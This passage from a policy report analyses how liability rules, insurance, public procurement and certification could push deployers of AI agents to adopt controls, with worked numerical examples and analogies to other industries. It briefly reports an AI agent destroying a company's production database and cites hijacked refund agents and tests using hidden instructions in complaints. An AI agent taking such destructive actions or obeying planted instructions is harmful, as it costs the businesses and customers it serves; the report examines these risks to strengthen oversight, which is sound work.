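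Dividing liability by fault fits this case best, and it depends on records. A court would want the token's permissions and documentation, Railway's log of the call, the agent's instructions and the exact software versions. It should give little weight to the agent's written "confession", which PocketOS's founder, Crane, quotes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Crane blames Cursor and Railway but is not a neutral witness, because Crane's own company gave the agent its access.

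The new EU directive would not have helped the rental firms even if it had applied, because it compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes. California's statute, if it governed the case, would stop the companies that developed, modified or used the AI from arguing in their defense that the agent acted autonomously, but they could still blame one another.

Railway may have been the party that could prevent the loss at the lowest cost, since a delay on deletions protects all its customers. After the incident, it broadened its policy of holding deleted data for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. A rule that divides liability only between deployer and developer would have given Railway no legal reason to do so earlier. *Delegation Rights* comes closer to providing one, because it also holds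 the host platform responsible for negligent security in its interface.

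## Can insurers turn liability into working controls?

A company that might have to pay for a large accident usually buys insurance, which gives its insurer a reason to want fewer accidents. Suppose the deployer in the $2m example is liable for the full $50m of harm and insures all of it. A fair premium, equal to the claims the insurer expects to pay, is $5m a year without controls and $1m with them, so spending $2m on controls saves the deployer $4m in premiums. A rich uninsured firm would have the same incentive. Insurance extends it to firms with few assets, because they must pay the premium every year whether or not an accident happens.

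### What the insurer needs to see

An insurer can offer the discount only if it knows which deployers have controls. Suppose half of them do, and an insurer that can't tell which half charges everyone the average, $3m a year. A deployer with controls then pays $5m a year, including the cost of the controls, while one without them pays $3m. Deployers stop building controls, and the premium rises to $5m. This is moral hazard, since deployers take less care because somebody else pays for their losses. Careful deployers that can afford to cover their own losses may also cancel their policies, because controls and uninsured losses together cost them only $3m a year on average. This is adverse selection, which leaves the insurer with the riskiest customers.

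An inspection before cover starts can restore the incentive to install controls, even if the inspector makes mistakes. Suppose deployers that pass get the full $4m discount, and the inspector misjudges one deployer in four. Controls then raise a deployer's chance of passing from 25% to 75%, which is worth $2m on average, just enough to pay for them. If the inspector were less accurate, the deployer would be better off skipping the controls and hoping to pass.

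An insurer that cannot inspect can make the customer pay the first part of any loss, called a deductible. To make controls worth their cost, the deductible would have to be $25m, the same as the minimum asset requirement in the earlier example. A deductible that large removes half of the cover, and a firm with $15m in assets couldn't pay it.

The insurer can also make controls a condition of the policy. It charges every deployer $1m and refuses to pay if the controls were off when the accident happened, so it only has to investigate deployers that file claims. A deployer with $50m would keep its controls on, because switching them off saves $2m but exposes it to an expected loss of $5m. A judgment-proof deployer with $15m would switch them off, because its expected loss is only $1.5m. If it then had an accident, its victims would share $15m instead of $50m. The condition is also hard to enforce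 without logs that show what was running.

Insurers can learn from claims which controls work. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the best example, which comes from medicine. American malpractice insurers and the anaesthetists' professional society pooled confidential claims and used them to write safer procedures. Doctors who adopted the procedures paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, although other advances in medicine may explain part of the drop. Similarly, an insurer that had paid several claims for hijacked AI agents that issue refunds could require all its customers to adopt the fix.

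### When insurance reduces harm

An insurer cannot improve on a deployer that already pays for all its harm and judges its risks correctly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore looks for distortions that an insurer could correct. A firm may be unable to pay for the harm it could cause, its founders may be overconfident, or it may neglect safety research that its rivals could copy. Insurance then reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard that the cover creates. The article finds that insurers do most to prevent losses when

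- they sell a few large policies, because inspecting many small customers costs too much;
- a single loss could be catastrophic, so they cannot wait for claims to show them the risk;
- they specialise in one industry, or their customers own them, as in a mutual insurer;
- the law is clear and strict, so they gain less from helping a careless customer win in court; and
- they face little competition, because a rival can otherwise poach a customer they have paid to make safer.

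The last two conditions interact. In negligence cases, courts tend to compare a firm with the rest of its industry, so a dominant insurer may profit from keeping the industry's standards low.

The article applies these conditions to frontier developers and concludes that the government would have to make them buy insurance. Judgment-proof firms would not insure voluntarily, overconfident founders buy too little cover, and insurers tend to exclude catastrophes. The proposed mandate would require a few developers to carry perhaps $2bn or more of cover for named catastrophes and bar them from using a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell that much, so developers would have to form a mutual, or the government would make insurers form a joint pool. Either would have enough at stake to study the danger closely.

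The author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents, though AIUC did not fund the article. AIUC also led the work on *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose co-authors include staff from other insurers and from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Does the argument carry over to deployers?

Much insurance does not lead to working controls. In the article's example of a badly designed mandate, many developers and deployers must each buy about $100m of cover, and insurers can exclude catastrophes. Insurers would spread their efforts over many small policies and mostly wait for claims, while the largest companies would insure themselves through captives. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) is more favourable to a mandate for developers or deployers, and compares it with compulsory car insurance,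 which guarantees victims a minimum of compensation. A broad mandate could guarantee that compensation without making anyone's agents safer.

An insurer that cannot judge controls can still discourage reckless deployment by charging according to sector and scale. Take the deployer that could launch in four countries, where its agents would earn $6m, $4m, $2.5m and $1.5m. If the insurer charges $5m per country regardless of controls, the deployer builds none and launches only in the first country, for a gain of $1m. If controls cut the premium to $1m per country, it would build them and launch in two countries, for a gain of $4m.

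Insurers' influence also depends on the size of the possible loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites studies of pollution in which insurance sometimes increased frequent small releases but appeared to reduce catastrophic ones. If AI follows that pattern, insurers will do little about a retailer's everyday refund errors. A $50m leak of bank details is more likely to concern them, but people in the industry told the paper's author that insurers give special attention only to policies above about $100m. Insurers are therefore more likely to send deployers a standard questionnaire than an on-site engineer, unless inspection becomes much cheaper.

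### Exclusions and silent cover

Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent" cover, meaning policies that neither include nor exclude AI. Premiums for these policies do not take the agent into account, so customers do not get a lower premium for controlling it. Customers also cannot be sure of a payout. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning that silent wording could lead to disputes over claims.

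Insurers are now removing this cover. More than 60 American insurance groups have filed to exclude AI losses, and state regulators have approved over 80% of insurers' requests, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, sponsored by Fathom. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A company could then lose its cover merely because the person suing it mentioned AI. Others are holding exclusions in reserve. AIG, for example, obtained the option to use one but said it had no current plans to. In July 2026, the organisation that writes much of the industry's standard wording confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents.

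Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most brokers' clients haven't checked their policies for them. The chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

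CSIS treats the exclusions mainly as an obstacle to AI adoption, but they can also improve incentives. Under silent cover, the deployer in the example saves nothing by building controls. If its insurer excludes AI, a deployer that can afford to pay for the harm has good reason to build them. This works only if the exclusion is clear enough for the deployer to know about it. An exclusion also does little to motivate the firm with $15m, and that firm's victims lose the insurance money as well.

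### Specialist cover and AIUC-1

A few insurers sell policies that cover AI explicitly. CSIS describes these among others.

| Seller | What it covers | Limits and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system that misses an agreed level of accuracy | Insurer and customer set the target in advance |
| Armilla | Poor performance, invented answers, regulatory violations | Up to $25m |
| AIUC | AI agents | Up to $50m, with AIUC-1 certification |
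| AXA XL | Poisoned data, infringement, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models |

The largest of these limits would just cover the $50m leak, but not its legal costs. The AXA XL policy would not help retailers that rent their models, and they may need insurance most. OpenAI's standard business terms, for example, cap its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A retailer that spends $300,000 a year on the model could therefore recover at most $300,000 from OpenAI for most kinds of harm.

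AIUC-1, a safety and reliability standard for AI agents, is the clearest attempt to make insurance depend on controls. Outside evaluators test certified systems every quarter. The voice-software company ElevenLabs became a named policyholder in February 2026. In August, Lovable became the first coding-agent platform to earn the certificate, which comes with cover from underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market (Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*). In October, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) joined AIUC to offer a certification covering the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

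Trout and colleagues argue that insurers have a stronger incentive than ordinary auditors to judge controls honestly, because they pay claims when their judgment is wrong. That incentive is weaker if one company awards the certificate and another pays the claims. ElevenLabs and Lovable supply tools to other businesses, and a certificate for a tool cannot show whether the retailer using it has set a $200 refund limit. An insurer covering the businesses that use these tools would also have to check each one's settings.

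### What makes agents hard to insure

In 2025, the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, found that generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of whether private insurers can cover a risk. According to CSIS, the most serious problem is that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether their customers' claimed controls exist. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. Deloitte found that only about one business in five has mature governance for AI agents, which suggests that many of these underwriters are mistaken, although some may have picked safer customers.

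The questions insurers already ask about computer security may not help much with AI risk. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence on AI risk to insurers, says that standard security controls made no difference in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

Past losses are also a poor guide to future ones. CSIS lists losses from false AI-generated content ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, in a case involving Air Canada's chatbot, to $25m, at an engineering firm deceived by a deepfake of its executives. Trout and colleagues estimate that harmful incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, but they consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions and think the worst incidents are becoming more severe. They also cite evidence that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles about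 every four months. At that rate, that length would grow eightfold during a one-year policy for a customer that always used the latest model.

Shared models create a different problem, because one failure can cause losses for many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers with good controls, each with a 2% yearly chance of a $50m loss, and collects $1m a year from each. If the failures are independent, it expects 20 losses a year, which cost the $1bn it collects. Even a one-in-100 year would bring only about 31 losses, or $1.55bn. If all 1,000 use the same model and can fail only together, the average is still $1bn a year, but the insurer has a 2% chance each year of owing $50bn. It would have to hold far more capital and charge customers for it. The danger is realistic because three companies supply the models for over 80% of deployments.

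Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers exclude failures that start with the model's supplier. Insurers would then need good logs to tell a faulty model from a badly configured agent. A deployer would have more reason to fix its own settings, but would be uninsured against mistakes that only the supplier could prevent.

Two American law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think such worries will prove exaggerated. They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop, as one did for cyber insurance.

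### Did cyber insurance improve security?

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, began in the late 1990s and took about 20 years to become an ordinary business purchase. As with AI, insurers first excluded digital losses from standard policies and then sold separate coverage for them.

Cyber insurance has done well as a business. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that claims took only 32.4% of cyber premiums in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, which cost insurers about $3bn. Some of that loss, however, fell on other types of policy. The drug company Merck, for example, claimed about $1.4bn under its property insurance. Cyber claims jumped in 2020 and 2021, which the article attributes to the pandemic, and insurers quickly raised their prices. Claims and prices have since returned to their earlier levels. These figures show that insurers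 can price the market as a whole and exclude much of the risk they fear, but not that customers became more secure.

The evidence on security is less encouraging. According to CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study that cyber insurance had largely failed to regulate its customers. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, required few security measures and enforced those requirements inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped finance more attacks. Some insurers hired lawyers who kept damaging facts about breaches hidden, making it harder for others to learn from those breaches.

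Insurers did spread some good practices. Many would not sell cover to a company without multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. According to CSIS, insurers' questionnaires became a standard security checklist, but insurers never gained the means to see inside their customers' systems. A checklist can make a control common without showing whether companies use it properly.

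Lower premiums alone could hardly have led policyholders to adopt controls. A typical cyber premium is 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit, or $25,000 to $250,000 a year for $50m of cover. Even waiving the whole premium would offset at most an eighth of the cost of the $2m controls. If those premiums reflect the true risk, controls that expensive aren't worth building. If AI insurers charge similar rates for a much larger risk, their discounts will be too small to pay for controls, and insurers could get deployers to build them only by making them a condition of cover.

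Insurers can do better when they see how customers behave. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites an American study of car insurance in which safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring in return for a possible discount, and became 30% safer still once monitored. Nobody has comparable results for agents, but an agent may be easier to test than a company's whole network. An insurer could send a copy of the refund agent 1,000 complaints containing hidden instructions, count the refunds it wrongly issues, and measure how long the stop button takes to work. Trout and colleagues want insurers to base prices partly on such tests and to track customers' AI use through the companies that supply the models. Customers would have to agree to this, and a deployer that fears its records could help victims sue may choose an insurer that asks for less information.

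## How could market expectations make controls a condition of doing business?

If enough customers refuse to buy from companies whose agents lack controls, a deployer has to build controls to stay in business, even if those controls mostly prevent harm to other people. This pressure is harder to avoid than an insurer's, because a deployer can look for an insurer that asks fewer questions but cannot replace its customers so easily.

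### Expectations about competitors and about the law

Customers, lenders, investors and auditors expect a competent deployer to have certain controls already in place. A company without a stop button, for example, may lose a contract or pay more to borrow. What deployers expect the law to require in a few years also affects which system they should install today, because adding controls to a finished system usually costs more than building them in.

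The cloud company Oracle says that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is widely expected to become the baseline. It also says that pursuing the standard prepares the company for rules such as the EU's AI Act.

For the deployer in the $2 million example, controls cost $1.2m a year more than they save. Suppose it is installing a new system, and adding the controls later would cost an extra $3m in rebuilding. If a law will certainly require them in a year, waiting saves $1.2m but costs $3m, so the deployer builds them in now. If the law might never pass, the deployer builds them in now only if $3m multiplied by the probability it assigns to the law passing exceeds what it would save by waiting.

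| Time until the rule applies | Saved by waiting | Confidence needed to build now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.2m | 40% |
| 2 years 4 months | $2.8m | 93% |
| 3 years | $3.6m | Waiting is cheaper even if the rule is certain |

The EU postponed deployers' main duties by 16 months, to December 2027. A deployer that learned of a delay of that length a year before the original date would need 93% confidence, instead of 40%, to justify the spending. It might also expect another postponement, which could lower its confidence. If the new date holds, the delay only postpones the spending, because in December 2026 the date is again a year away and the deployer again needs only 40% confidence. The AI Act's exemption for systems already in service weakens the incentive further.

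Doubt about what a rule will contain has a similar effect. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) reports that three US bank regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on model risk, while still holding each bank responsible for governing it. A federal initiative is still writing American standards for agents. Suppose a bank sees an even chance that the rule will require a different design from the one it would build now. Building now then saves an average of $1.5m in rebuilding costs, instead of the $3m it would save if the design were known. Even if the rule is certain to come, building early pays only if the rule is less than 15 months away, compared with 30 months for a known design.

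### The tipping point

Suppose the deployer handles complaints for other companies and earns a margin of $6m a year from this work. Controls have a net cost of $1.2m, so they pay for themselves once 20% of that margin depends on having them.

Customers rarely insist on something that hardly any supplier offers, because they would have few suppliers left to choose from. They are more likely to demand what is already common. In the simplest version, the share of each deployer's margin that depends on controls equals s, the share of deployers that already have them. A deployer then gains this much by building:

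$6m × s − $1.2m

| Deployers with controls | Margin that depends on controls | Result of building |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $1.2m loss |
| 10% | $0.6m | $0.6m loss |
| 20% | $1.2m | $0 |
| 50% | $3.0m | $1.8m gain |
| 100% | $6.0m | $4.8m gain |

If adoption is below 20%, deployers with controls are better off dropping them, and adoption falls to zero. Above 20%, it is better for those without controls to build them, so adoption rises until everyone has them. The same companies, with the same costs, can therefore end up with full adoption or none, depending on where adoption starts.

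In the earlier example, two firms could infect each other, and both were better off if both built controls. Here, unless customers pay more for the service, each deployer makes $1.2m less when everyone builds controls than when nobody does, while other people gain $3.2m per deployer. Deployers as a group therefore have some reason to resist the change and none to start it.

The tipping point is the $1.2m shortfall divided by the margin at stake, so it would be 40% if only $3m were at stake. It also rises if customers react slowly. If the share of margin that depends on controls is the square of adoption, so that 10% adoption puts only 1% of margin at risk, the tipping point is about 45%.

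Rapid growth in agent use can push the share of companies with controls back below the level at which customers would require them. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, cite KPMG figures in which the share of organisations using agents rose from 11% to 42% between the first and third quarters of 2025. Suppose 110 companies use agents and 30% of them have controls. If another 310 companies start using agents before customers change their terms, and only 10% of those have controls, the overall share with controls falls to about 15%. Customers may then come to regard uncontrolled agents as normal.

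### How a large buyer could move the market

A public purchaser can insist on controls whatever other customers do. Suppose it provides 15% of deployers' combined margin. If it spreads its business evenly, each deployer risks $0.9m by refusing, which is too little to make any of them build the controls. If it concentrates the same business on a quarter of deployers, it provides 60% of their margin, and each of them risks $3.6m. Those deployers build the controls, adoption reaches 25%, and other customers begin to insist on controls too. The remaining deployers now risk $1.5m each by refusing, so they also build them. Adoption would then last even if the purchaser later dropped its demand.

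A purchaser with limited money has more influence as the main customer of some suppliers than as a minor customer of all of them. Card networks have had that kind of influence over payment security, and browser makers have had it over web encryption.

Deployers that build controls early because they expect a law can also move the market. If postponing the law cuts their share from a quarter of deployers to a tenth, the market may stay at zero for much longer than the delay.

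### What public and private buyers demand

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the federal government, has written controls into its terms for buying AI. Its clause on large language models took effect on 19 October 2026 and covers agents as well as chatbots. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, a contractor must

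- tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens the model's guardrails;
- report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours;
- accept automated government tests for safety, bias and truthfulness;
- let the government suspend use of the model at any time; and
- supply the documentation and technical means to configure the system, where compliance depends on configuration.

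These terms override conflicting terms of service and bind subcontractors that do AI work involving government data. GSA issued the clause as a policy it could use immediately, before formal rulemaking. A public buyer can therefore change its suppliers' incentives faster than a legislature can, but it can also withdraw the policy more easily.

The government is the deployer in these contracts, so the clause helps it control AI that someone else supplies. The clause generally doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses only inside its own business, so a contractor could meet every term and still run a payments agent with no spending limit.

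Even a buyer as large as GSA had to bargain with suppliers over its AI clause. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have gone into all GSA contracts for AI capabilities. In March GSA extended the comment period and postponed the clause (GovWin (2026), *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*). By June it had narrowed the clause to language models that process government data, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still objected (Will (2026), *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The contractors' association PSC (2026) asked for a phased start and lighter compliance burdens. A small retailer negotiating with the same suppliers would have much less influence.

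Some benefits could still reach private buyers. A supplier that builds a suspension feature for the government may find it cheaper to include the feature in every customer's version. But a right to notice of model changes exists only in the contract, so other customers have to ask for it. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, suggests that they copy GSA's approach, which gives the buyer notice of a change, access to the new model and time to test it.

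Public buyers also have other priorities. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) calls procurement the "first line of defense" for responsible AI in the public sector in *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use*. But Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon's new purchasing guidance supports President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Requiring a model to be politically neutral does not limit which payments it can make.

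There is less evidence that private buyers insist on controls. In the Newsweek opinion article *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, Sweeney (2026) complains that vendors' sales pitches rarely cover what happens after the customer signs. The article is mostly about whether products deliver what vendors promise. If buyers often don't demand proof of that, they probably don't demand a timed test of the stop button either.

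### What a certificate proves

A certificate saves each customer from inspecting every supplier. The Estonian standards body, EVS, describes *ISO/IEC 42001* as the first international standard for AI management systems. It sets requirements for how an organisation governs its AI.

The certificate is useful to companies that sell AI services or advice. KPMG (2026) announced that its Canadian firm had earned it, and said the experience would help the firm advise clients. In a KPMG survey, 82% of Canadian business leaders said concerns about data security, privacy and risk had made them pause or slow parts of their AI strategy. Those concerns could create demand for certified suppliers, although the question was about the leaders' own plans and KPMG sells AI governance services.

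The advisory firm BDO reports in *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust* that formal certification is less common where a company uses AI only internally. This fits the tipping-point model, since customers have little reason to ask about an agent they never deal with. It also leaves the same gap as the GSA clause.

Nobody can easily tell how close an industry is to a tipping point. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 96,709 certificates worldwide for ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, but does not list ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard.

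A more serious problem arises if deployers can obtain certificates cheaply without working controls. Suppose a certificate costs a deployer $0.3m a year and customers accept it without further checks. The certificate pays for itself once 5% of the $6m margin depends on it, whereas real controls pay for themselves only once 20% does. The whole market could then become certified without becoming safer, a form of proxy compliance.

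An audit can prevent this without being very accurate. If every customer demands the certificate, a deployer that fails the audit loses its full $6m margin, so a 20% chance of being caught is enough to offset the controls' $1.2m shortfall. If only half of the margin depends on the certificate, the audit has to catch 40% of deployers that lack controls. But auditors have a reason to be lenient, because the companies they inspect usually pay them.

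In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) argues that today's AI audits are not binding, and that ISO certification shows only that an organisation followed the right procedures. Saparning proposes a certificate for each deployment, with scores for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability. Every score would have to reach its own threshold, so good paperwork could not make up for a missing shutdown mechanism. Buyers and insurers could check the certificate electronically, and the issuer could revoke it after an incident. Because each jurisdiction would set the thresholds, the scheme would work more like a government licence than a private quality mark.

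Certificates can also become outdated. Joshi and colleagues describe financial companies that gradually relax an agent's approval requirements, until it has far more authority than it had in the cautious pilot they first assessed. An auditor who visited only at launch would miss the change. Quarterly tests like AIUC-1's shorten the time such a change can go unnoticed.

### Lenders, investors and auditors

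Credit markets can react quickly to weaknesses in how a company is run. Sweeney notes that the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook on Nvidia after the chipmaker temporarily lost its chief executive and had no formal succession plan. If lenders treated missing AI controls the same way, an interest rate only 0.3 percentage points higher would cost a deployer with $400m of debt an extra $1.2m a year, enough to make controls worth their cost.

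A well-informed lender would probably charge less than that. In the $2 million example, missing controls cost the deployer an extra $0.8m a year in expected losses, and a lender suffers only if those losses stop the deployer from repaying. Shareholders bear more of the loss, but they have no more reason than the deployer to count the $3.2m that falls on outsiders. (A pension fund that also owns shares in the companies an agent might harm is an exception.)

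Investors can correct managers who underestimate the risk to their own company, but they need comparable disclosures to do so, such as the share of each company's agents with a tested stop signal. In KPMG's survey, four in five Canadian leaders said their boards were already discussing AI, but those boards may not be asking for such figures. Auditors also need a standard to check the figures against, and the bank regulators' guidance does not provide one for agents.

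### What incident reports can teach customers

Customers find it hard to judge controls from a supplier's record because serious accidents are rare. In the $2 million example, a deployer has a 10% yearly chance of an accident without controls and a 2% chance with them. Suppose a customer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a supplier has controls. A year without an accident raises that estimate to only 52%, and ten such years raise it to 70%. An accident in the first year lowers it to 17%.

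Smaller failures and near misses happen more often than large failures, so reports of them would help customers learn faster. But a deployer with good logs will find more failures to report than one with no logs. If customers judge deployers only by the number of reports, they will punish the deployer that monitors its agents. Mandatory reporting reduces this problem only if somebody checks for unreported incidents.

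Under the GSA clause, contractors report violations to the government's contracting officer. Other customers don't see those reports unless the government shares them, so the reports improve the government's decisions but don't change what other buyers expect.

### Singapore's framework for agents

A government can also shape expectations by publishing advice. In January 2026, Singapore launched a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, whether they build or buy them (MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026)). Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Raji and Bashir found no other formal framework devoted to agentic AI.

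Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) revised its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework advises deployers to limit each agent's tools and access, require human approval for irreversible actions, test agents before launch and monitor them afterwards. It also suggests measuring how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take, since reviewers who rarely refuse or who answer very quickly may be approving everything.

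IMDA's advice on suppliers bears most directly on market expectations. IMDA tells deployers to settle responsibilities in the contract and to ask for narrow access keys, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of the tools it uses. If a supplier cannot provide these features, the deployer should consider another supplier, build its own system or give the agent less to do. A supplier without them therefore risks losing the sale. The new version of the guidance also separates the duties of platform providers from those of application developers, which helps a buyer work out whom to ask (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

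The framework includes case studies that other companies can copy. Dayos, a business-software company, sorted its internal IT requests by how much damage a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it and whether a human could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Companies contributed these case studies, so the examples show that such controls are practical but not how many deployers use them. Comparing supplier contracts signed before and after January 2026, in Singapore and elsewhere, would give better evidence of whether the advice has changed what buyers demand.

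### When the people at risk are not the customers

The tipping point rises if some customers never ask about controls, or cannot tell whether a supplier has them. Let q be the share of margin from customers who would ever insist on controls, and p the chance that their checks expose a supplier without them. Then

tipping point = 20% / (q × p)

If q and p are both 50%, the tipping point is 80%. If q × p is below 20%, there is no tipping point, because controls cost a deployer more than they return even when every other deployer has them.

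Customers have the most reason to insist on controls that prevent harm to themselves, so a retailer that hires the deployer will care more about a limit on refunds than about protecting shoppers' bank details.

A retailer that would have to pay for a leak can press a deployer to adopt controls. This can work even if the deployer has too few assets to pay damages and so has little to fear from a court, because it could still lose its largest customer.

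### Can expectations shift without a law or a disaster?

Market expectations have already made some controls a condition of doing business, although governments are involved in most of the examples. No general law makes Oracle or KPMG seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but Oracle connects its decision with expected regulation. The GSA clause comes from a government acting as a customer. Singapore's framework is voluntary, but a state agency wrote it and existing law backs it. Purely private demand is most likely to spread for controls that protect the buyer, such as suspension rights, logs and notice of model changes. Customers will probably need a legal or public reason to care about harm to outsiders.

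A visible disaster could push customer demand past the tipping point, because it would reveal more about a supplier than years without accidents and many customers would learn of it at once. Their interest might not last. In the example, adoption falls back to zero if customers stop insisting on controls before a fifth of deployers have built them. Once more than a fifth have, controls keep spreading even after the disaster has left the news.

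## What happened when other industries used these levers?

Most rules for AI agents are too new to show how deployers respond to them, but governments and companies have used similar levers against other risks, and economists have measured some of the results. Those results apply best to AI where people can see the harm, outsiders can check the controls, and the technology changes slowly enough for rules to keep up. How well they apply also depends on whether a gatekeeper, such as a payment network, can refuse access to firms that lack controls.

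### France's 50-employee threshold

Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees, and an unusual number of firms stop just short of that size. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses the distribution of firm sizes to estimate what the laws cost. In the model, better managers run larger firms, so without a threshold the number of firms would fall smoothly as size increases. The threshold leads some managers who would have employed 52 or 55 people to stay at 49, and more of them do so when the laws cost more.

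Using data on all firms from 1995 to 2007, Garicano and colleagues found that the laws were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. Hiring a 50th worker therefore costs a firm about 1.15 salaries on top of the new worker's own. They estimated the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, with workers losing the most and small firms gaining.

The estimated loss depends heavily on an assumption about wages. It drops to 1.3% of GDP if wages can fall freely, and an earlier version of the study, using data from 2002 to 2007, gave a range from below 1% to above 5%. The estimate also leaves out any benefits of the laws. Some firms that report 49 employees may be under-reporting or may have moved staff to a second company.

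A size threshold for AI deployers would create the same temptation. Suppose a law requires controls once a company's agents serve a million people, the controls have a net cost of $1.2m a year, and each person served brings in $2 of annual profit. A deployer that crosses the threshold has to reach 1.6 million people before it earns more than it did at 999,999. Any deployer that would otherwise serve between 1 million and 1.6 million people would earn more by staying just below the threshold.

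Bunching could be worse for AI than it was in France. A French firm that stays at 49 employees gives up the work of the people it doesn't hire, while a deployer might be able to send its extra customers to an agent run by a sister company and lose little. A limit based on headcount would work especially badly, because agents let a company grow without hiring. But headcount can at least be checked from payroll records, and 50 employees meant much the same in 2007 as in 1995, whereas a limit on computing power becomes outdated much faster.

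### Medical implants and the supplier that left

In the 1980s, the American company Vitek made jaw implants that each contained about five cents' worth of polymer from DuPont. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which could afford to pay. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40m. Its revenue from these implants had been a few thousand dollars. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and several other large suppliers did the same.

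Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied what this did to the rest of the implant industry. Their model explains why a supplier would leave. Suppose implant makers would pay anything from 0 to 1 for a unit of material, in equal numbers at each price. A supplier that charges p sells 1 − p units. If it expects each unit to cost it l in lawsuits, and the material costs nothing to make, its profit is

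(p − l)(1 − p)

The supplier profits most by charging (1 + l)/2, and at that price it sells (1 − l)/2 units. With no lawsuits (l = 0), it serves half the market. If l is 0.5, it serves a quarter, and once l reaches 1, no price is profitable. Leaving the market costs the supplier little if it earns nearly all its money elsewhere.

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, using 46,645 patents filed between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, which were at the centre of the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. Patenting of the polymers did not fall noticeably.

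The loss of suppliers probably did reduce implant patenting by American firms. Galasso and Luo compared these firms with foreign implant makers, which faced the same American patients and courts but could more easily buy materials abroad. American firms' implant patenting fell even relative to theirs, which is hard to explain by patients' fear of implants or implant makers' fear of being sued themselves. In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Whether patients were worse off is less clear. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1bn a year, but this doesn't subtract the injuries that some of those devices would have caused.

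A later paper by Galasso and Luo, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), is more favourable to liability. It covers 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. During a mass lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, defendants became about 40% less likely to seek approval for a new product in the affected category. Other companies in that category cut back about half as much. Launches recovered once the lawsuit ended, and the slowdown did not spread to other categories.

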